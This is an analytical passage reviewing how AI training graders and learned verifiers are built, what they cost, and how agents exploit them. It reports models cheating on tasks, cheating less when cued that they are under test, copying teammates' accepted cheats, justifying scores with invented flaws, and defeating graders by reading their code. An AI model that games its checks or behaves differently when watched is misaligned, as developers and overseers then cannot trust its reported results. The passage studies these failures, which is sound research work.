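Low cheating rates may partly reflect models recognising a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. Adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered the rate to 7%. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

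Cheating rates also vary a lot between benchmarks. Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had a rate of 4.1% on Gray Swan's benchmark, but on one that peralice is helping to develop, Fable cheated about 10% of the time and Opus about 30%.

An agent's instructions and its exposure to other agents' work can matter even more. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with agents based on six frontier models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any other agent's work. Some may have read that instruction as permission. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted.

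A cheat still influenced other agents after it was caught. When an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of the agents that saw the cheat still cheated. A monitor for a team of agents therefore has to keep rejected work out of the shared record as well as deny it a reward.

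## Does learning the verifier remove human engineering or move it?

A developer who replaces unit tests with a learned verifier no longer has to write tests for every task, but someone still has to collect labels, write prompts and rubrics, and repair the verifier when agents exploit it. There are three main views of where this leads. The removal view is that learning will eventually remove most of the human work. The relocation view is that the work only moves to tasks like labeling and repair. The one-time view is that people still do the work, but do it once for many tasks.

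### The case for removal

The view that learning the verifier removes human engineering follows from Sutton's bitter lesson, which favors search and learning over built-in human knowledge. Sutton wanted researchers to build in methods for making discoveries rather than the discoveries themselves, and by that standard a hand-written unit test is a built-in discovery.

In a November 2001 note, Sutton (2001) held that the essential objective of AI is to hand a system responsibility for its own decisions and organisation. Three days later, in *Verification, The Key to AI*, Sutton (2001) argued that a system can maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself.

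Sutton's main example was chess. Programmers gave many early chess programs advice about which moves to make in which positions. As the advice accumulated, the rules interacted in unexpected ways and needed constant maintenance, and programs that searched through possible moves soon did better. Sutton's slogan was "Never program anything bigger than your head". SWE-Universe has 807,693 tasks, each with its own tests, which is far more than a person could keep in their head.

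Search still left some of the work to people. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, searched for its moves but judged positions with a scoring function that people had tuned. Sutton contrasted it with the backgammon program TD-Gammon, which assessed and improved its own scoring function. If learning the verifier removes human engineering, verifiers for agents should make the same shift, from being tuned by people to being improved by the system itself.

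However, most learned verifiers fail Sutton's own test. In another note, Sutton (2001) asks what it would take for a robot to verify that something is a chair. A robot that can try to sit down can measure whether it succeeded and correct its chair detector without help, whereas a robot with only a visual detector would still rely on people to say which things are chairs.

A reward model trained on people's preferences is like the chair detector. A unit test is closer to sitting down, because it runs the program and checks the result, although a person chose what to try. Sutton also warned that such checks are hard to build. Saying there is a book on the table is easy, but specifying what seeing it and picking it up should feel like is very complex. His notes therefore support systems that test their work against the world, which differs from training a judge on labels.

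### The case for relocation

In *Agentic Game Development as a Verifiable Trajectory Data Engine*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) interpret the bitter lesson differently. They argue that learning scaled well in games, code and mathematics because something already defined success, such as the rules of the game or the result of running a program. TD-Gammon, for example, didn't have to learn what counts as winning.

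Where no easy and reliable check exists, developers need extra data, computation and human annotation, which Zhou and colleagues call the "unverifiability tax". In their work on generating virtual worlds, a game engine can check whether objects collide but not whether a scene has the right mood, so a human reviewer gives final approval.

The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* also treats verification as core infrastructure that developers must keep rebuilding as agents improve. One of the rewards it studies comes from users' reactions to a coding agent. This moves some of the labelling to customers, who do it during their own work.

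In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) says that demand for specialised knowledge compounds as models become more capable. Brendan Foody runs Mercor, a company that supplies human experts to AI developers, so he has an obvious interest in this being true. The claim is still plausible, because once models can do the routine tasks in a field, grading the remaining ones may require rarer expertise.

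### The case for a fixed cost

Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, observes that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. People can make checking even easier by "front-loading" some of the work. With an answer key, anyone can check a competition problem at a glance, and with good test cases, they can check a program quickly. People do this preparation only once, however many attempts the grader later checks.

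Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do that task. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

- Everyone agrees what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The score closely tracks quality.
- The score can rank solutions, not just pass or fail them.

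A learned verifier can help with the last four. It can't create agreement about what a good solution is, so people still have to choose a standard.

Jason Wei writes about preparing individual tasks, not about learned verifiers. The view that building a verifier is a one-time effort extends his point to preparing one verifier for thousands of tasks. How well this works depends on how hard it is to automate the check. Wei gives the example of a large website, which takes a team of engineers years to write but which any layperson can check quickly. *The Verification Horizon*, by contrast, says that for coding agents, reliable verification has become harder than producing a complex solution. The Qwen Team's own web-page judges disagreed with people on most individual comparisons, so a check that is quick for a person can still be hard to automate.

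### What people contribute to four graders

The table compares what humans contributed to four graders: the tests in SWE-Universe, the reward model SWE-RM, rubric judges for medical questions, and DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier for mathematical proofs.

| Input | Test suite | SWE-RM | Rubric judge | Proof verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Programmers usually wrote the tests for each fix | Came from tests, through the labels | Physicians, or a model with a reference answer, wrote a list for each question | Developers wrote one rubric for all proofs and another for critiques |
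| Labels | None | Results of running tests on about 100,000 attempts | None if the judge is an off-the-shelf model | Experts scored proofs and critiques, and models later labelled new proofs |
| Prompts | Instructions for the agent that builds each task and the model that reviews it | A request for a yes or no | Instructions for the judge and for any model that writes rubrics | Instructions for writing, verifying and revising proofs, and for checking critiques |
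| Data mixture | Rules for selecting pull requests | Two successes for every failure, from several agents and task collections | A choice of questions and subjects | 17,503 competition problems, with proofs sampled across subjects |
| Audits | People annotated tasks to test the automatic reviewer | Developers measured ranking and calibration on 500 tasks that people had checked | Stronger models regraded the answers | Experts checked the automatic labels and marked the final proofs |
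| Repairs | Developers cleaned project histories, restricted networks and added a monitor | Developers would change the data and retrain | Researchers regrouped, rewrote or randomly dropped criteria | Developers added a second model to catch invented flaws |

All four graders require human work. Moving from tests to a learned verifier reduces the number of criteria people write, from a separate set for each task to as little as a single rubric for all proofs. But developers then have to choose training data and check the trained model.

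SWE-RM still depends on tests because its training labels came from them, but it can grade attempts at tasks that have no tests. This suggests that learning the verifier makes human engineering a one-time effort rather than removing it. The test suite itself wasn't purely human work, since models built the containers and scripts and reviewed the tasks.

### DeepSeekMath-V2's proof verifier

*DeepSeekMath-V2* is the best evidence that learning the verifier removes human engineering, because models took over the labelling of proofs in the final stages of training, although people did much more at the start.

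The developers wrote a rubric with three scores: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a generally sound proof with minor errors or missing details, and 0 for a proof with a fatal error or serious gap. They collected 17,503 problems from contests on the website Art of Problem Solving, favouring olympiads, team selection tests and recent problems that explicitly required a proof. A language model wrote and repeatedly revised proofs for these problems, and mathematical experts scored a random sample of the proofs.

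The verifier then learned by reinforcement learning to describe a proof's flaws and give it a score. Provided that its output had the required format, its reward was:

reward = 1 − |verifier's score − experts' score|

If the experts gave a proof 0.5 and the verifier gave it 1, for example, the verifier earned 0.5.

#### Checking the critic

Under this reward, the verifier could give a flawed proof the right score, justify it with a flaw that didn't exist, and still earn the full reward. So the experts also scored a set of the verifier's critiques, judging whether the flaws were real and whether they justified the score. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict these scores. The developers multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a critique rated 0 earned nothing even if its score for the proof was right.

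The meta-verifier's average rating of the critiques' quality rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier scored proofs as accurately as before. Because the verifier was trained to earn high ratings from the meta-verifier, experts might have found a smaller improvement in the critiques.

The policy, which wrote the proofs, also had to assess its own work. Its reward was:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

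The self-assessment score was high if the policy gave its proof about the same score as the verifier did and the meta-verification approved its critique. If the verifier gives a proof 0, a policy that reports the failure and explains it correctly earns 0.24, while one that rates the proof as perfect earns 0. The policy therefore earns a higher reward for reporting a failure accurately than for falsely reporting success, as long as the verifier detects the failure.

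#### Replacing the labellers

As the policy improved, experts needed more time to find the flaws in its proofs. The developers first helped them by supplying several of the verifier's critiques for each proof. They found that reviewing a critique was easier than finding a flaw from scratch, and then automated the review as well:

1. The verifier writes several independent critiques of a proof.
2. Whenever a critique reports a flaw, the meta-verifier assesses it several times. The critique is valid if most of those assessments confirm it.
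3. The lowest score in any critique becomes the proof's label, provided that enough valid critiques gave that score.
4. If no reported flaw holds up, the label is 1. The developers discard any proof that this procedure can't settle, or send it to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human annotation entirely. The developers report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments.

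Repeated critiques help because a verifier that misses a flaw once may catch it the next time. For example, a hypothetical verifier that detects a certain flaw only 20% of the time would miss it in all 16 critiques just 2.8% of the time, if its attempts are independent. But if the verifier can't detect that kind of flaw at all, extra critiques make no difference. The flawed proof gets a label of 1, and the next round of training trains the verifier to accept the same flaw.

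The expert checks guard against this, so they matter even if they cover few proofs. A formal proof checker could also catch such flaws, but only if someone translated the proof into a formal language.

#### How much human scoring remained

Experts supplied the initial scores for proofs and critiques, checked the later automatic labels, and graded the finished system's work. They judged that it fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

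*DeepSeekMath-V2* describes the procedure in detail but doesn't give the number of proofs that experts scored or the number of rounds that used their labels, so we can't calculate how much of the scoring the automation removed. If experts labelled none of the unsettled proofs in the last two rounds, the developers must have discarded them, and the verifier wasn't trained on the cases that were hardest for it to judge.

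Humans also still set the criteria. Under the rubric, a proof can rely on a result from a published paper only if it proves that result too. That makes sense for a competition, but mathematicians routinely cite earlier results in research papers. A verifier for research would need a different rule and probably different expert scores.

This case supports a limited form of the removal view. Models can take over the labelling once experts have shown them a standard, at least where experts largely agree on what is correct. The case doesn't meet Sutton's chair test, because the verifier has nothing to try out and instead learns from other judgments about the proof.

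### When a learned verifier saves time

A simple cost model shows what the fixed-cost view needs to be true. All its figures are invented. Suppose people spend 2 hours writing tests for each task. A learned verifier takes 5,000 hours to build, but people then spend only 0.1 hours on each task. With *N* tasks and *B* builds of the verifier, the total hours are:

tests = 2 × N

verifier = 5,000 × B + 0.1 × N

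The verifier takes 5,000 hours to build and saves 1.9 hours per task, so developers who build it B times break even after 5,000 × B / 1.9 tasks. That is about 2,630 tasks if they build it once and about 7,900 if they build it three times.

| Tasks | Tests | Verifier, built once | Verifier, built three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 hours | 5,100 hours | 15,100 hours |
| 2,630 | 5,260 hours | 5,263 hours | 15,263 hours |
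| 7,900 | 15,800 hours | 5,790 hours | 15,790 hours |
| 20,000 | 40,000 hours | 7,000 hours | 17,000 hours |

Building the verifier three times still saves work if there are enough tasks, but only because the number of builds stays fixed. If each build lasts for just 2,500 tasks, rebuilding takes 2 hours per task, and the 0.1 hours of routine work then makes the verifier more work than tests, however many tasks there are. With these figures, the verifier saves work only if each build lasts for more than about 2,630 tasks, so a need for frequent repairs would support the view that learning the verifier moves human engineering rather than removing it.

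A rebuild may take less time than the first build, because developers can reuse labels and prompts. If the second and third builds take 1,000 hours each, the break-even point falls from 7,900 tasks to about 3,700. The break-even point rises if tests take people less time to write. If models write most of each test and people spend only 0.2 hours per task, even a verifier built once would need 50,000 tasks to break even.

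The few real figures on working time vary widely. Rosset and colleagues' expert spent three weeks designing the Universal Verifier. If that was about 120 hours of work, the verifier would break even after 63 tasks in this model, although the three weeks exclude the time annotators spent labelling attempts. By comparison, Dan and colleagues' engineers spent an average of 0.55 hours per task just reviewing and repairing existing tests.

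The model also ignores quality. A verifier that saves 10,000 hours but trains a worse agent may be no bargain.

### What developers pay for tasks and rubrics

In early 2026, Barber and Denain published a survey of the market for training environments, based on interviews and messages with 18 people at AI labs and environment companies. In this market, a task is a prompt with a grader, and an environment is where the agent works, such as a copy of a website. Several interviewees said a task costs $200 to $2,000, and in rare cases $20,000.

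The price covers more than writing the grader once. One founder told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations to check against reward hacking". Another said finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. Buyers also worry that contractors will secretly use a language model to do the work.

The environments fit the fixed-cost view well. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm, copies of websites often cost about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds as one-time purchases. Barber and Denain heard of prices around $300,000 for high-quality copies of complex products such as Slack. One such environment may support hundreds of tasks, and at 300 tasks, a $300,000 copy would cost $1,000 per task. But developers still have to pay for each task's prompt and grader.

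Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) predicted in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that spending on each task would rise with the computing power used to train on it. They assumed that a training run would include 64 attempts at a task, each producing 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, for a total of $480. Using the task in five runs would cost $2,400 in computation. A developer spending that much would be unwise to save money on a poor task, so they expected task prices to reach a few thousand dollars within about a year.

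Their company, Mechanize, builds such tasks, so they have a reason to favour this conclusion. Most of the prices Barber and Denain heard a few months later were lower. The calculation also assumes that the price of a token stays the same. Still, the argument challenges the view that learning the verifier removes human engineering, because it implies that more computation makes careful human work on each task more valuable.

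#### Paying experts to write rubrics

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on people who train AI models, describes how people write some rubrics. A worker using the name Katya joined a Mercor project in which several hundred people invented questions for a chatbot, wrote ideal answers, and listed in detail what made each answer ideal. Every task took hours and then went to other workers for review. She never learned who the client was, and it ended the project within days of her starting.

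The job advertisement that led Katya to Mercor offered $45 an hour and up. At the high end of the market, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertised $400 an hour for attorneys. If writing a question, an answer and a rubric takes three hours, the first draft costs $135 at the lower rate and $1,200 at the higher one, before review.

According to the feature, this spending is an attempt to give other professions something like software's automatic tests. A program can check whether code runs, but no objective test can determine whether a financial analysis is good. AI companies have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars to write criteria for good work. 凤凰网 reports that about 30,000 professionals work through Mercor each week.

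*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) cites figures obtained by The Information, a technology news site. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would be roughly $410 million for those six months. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms.

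These totals cover many kinds of training data and evaluation, so the share spent on graders is unknown. They also can't show which of the three views is right, because total spending could rise even as human time per task falls, if developers train on many more tasks. Human hours per reliably graded task would be a better measure, but none of these reports gives that figure.

A hint comes from Mercor's forecast, reported by 茄子, that its gross margin will grow from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030. Contractors would receive at most 44% of its revenue, down from about two thirds. Total payments to experts could still grow, as Foody's argument requires, but each dollar of revenue would buy less of their time.

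### Can developers inspect the work that moves?

Rubrics and prompts are at least as easy to read as test code. A reader can go through DeepSeekMath-V2's three-level rubric in a minute and object to its rule about citing papers. But the rubric doesn't define exactly when a missing detail becomes a serious gap. The trained verifier sets that threshold, so reading the rubric isn't enough to predict the verifier's verdicts.

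Choices about training data are harder to inspect, because their effects may be impossible to guess. Shum and colleagues trained versions of their reward model on the same amount of data but with different proportions of successful and failed attempts. They then tested each version on attempts by one Qwen coding model:

| Successes to failures | Ranking accuracy (AUC) | Calibration error | Issues solved when picking from 32 attempts |
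|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 0.805 | 0.080 | 62.0% |
| 1 to 1 | 0.782 | 0.132 | 60.8% |
| 1 to 2 | 0.789 | 0.235 | 61.0% |
| 1 to 4 | 0.789 | 0.185 | 61.6% |
| 1 to 8 | 0.778 | 0.349 | 60.2% |

The calibration error more than quadrupled between the best and worst mixtures, but the share of issues solved fell by less than two points. A developer who looked only at the share solved would hardly have noticed the difference. Some of the extra calibration error might be harmless in training, since GRPO ignores an error that is the same for every attempt in a group, and ranking accuracy fell only slightly, but the table doesn't show which errors are harmless.

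Combining data sources had stranger effects. A verifier trained on the task collection SWE-rebench had a calibration error of 0.076, and one trained on SWE-smith had 0.033. Training on both raised the error to 0.138, but when Shum and colleagues added a third collection, it fell to 0.067. The same pattern appeared on attempts by a larger Qwen model. Developers could not have predicted this by reading the examples in each collection, so they have to train the verifier and measure its error.

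Test code is in principle easier to inspect than a learned verifier, because a programmer can see what a test demands, change it, and run it again. But someone has to read it, and SWE-Bench Pro's faults remained until 23 engineers went through its 731 tasks. SWE-Universe is so large that nobody will read all its tests. Sutton's warning that hand-maintained systems can't grow beyond what people can monitor therefore applies to large test suites as well as to learned verifiers.

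Repairs to a learned verifier are also harder to check. Fixing one hand-written test leaves the others unchanged, but retraining a judge on new examples may change its verdicts on any task, so the developer has to re-evaluate the whole judge. Until then, the policy can earn reward by exploiting any new flaws without anyone noticing.

Written critiques make a learned verifier easier to audit. If a critique describes a flaw that isn't in the proof, an expert can see the verifier's mistake, which a score of 0.5 alone would have hidden. The meta-verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2* was developed from this kind of review. But it checks only the flaws that the verifier reports, so experts still have to read some of the proofs that received full marks.

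Readable code can also help an attacker. In the hardening experiments by Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 defeated repaired graders far more often when it could read their code. A learned verifier has no short list of rules for an agent to read. But the policies Lyu and colleagues trained exploited their judges using only the rewards they received, so hiding a grader gives limited protection during training.
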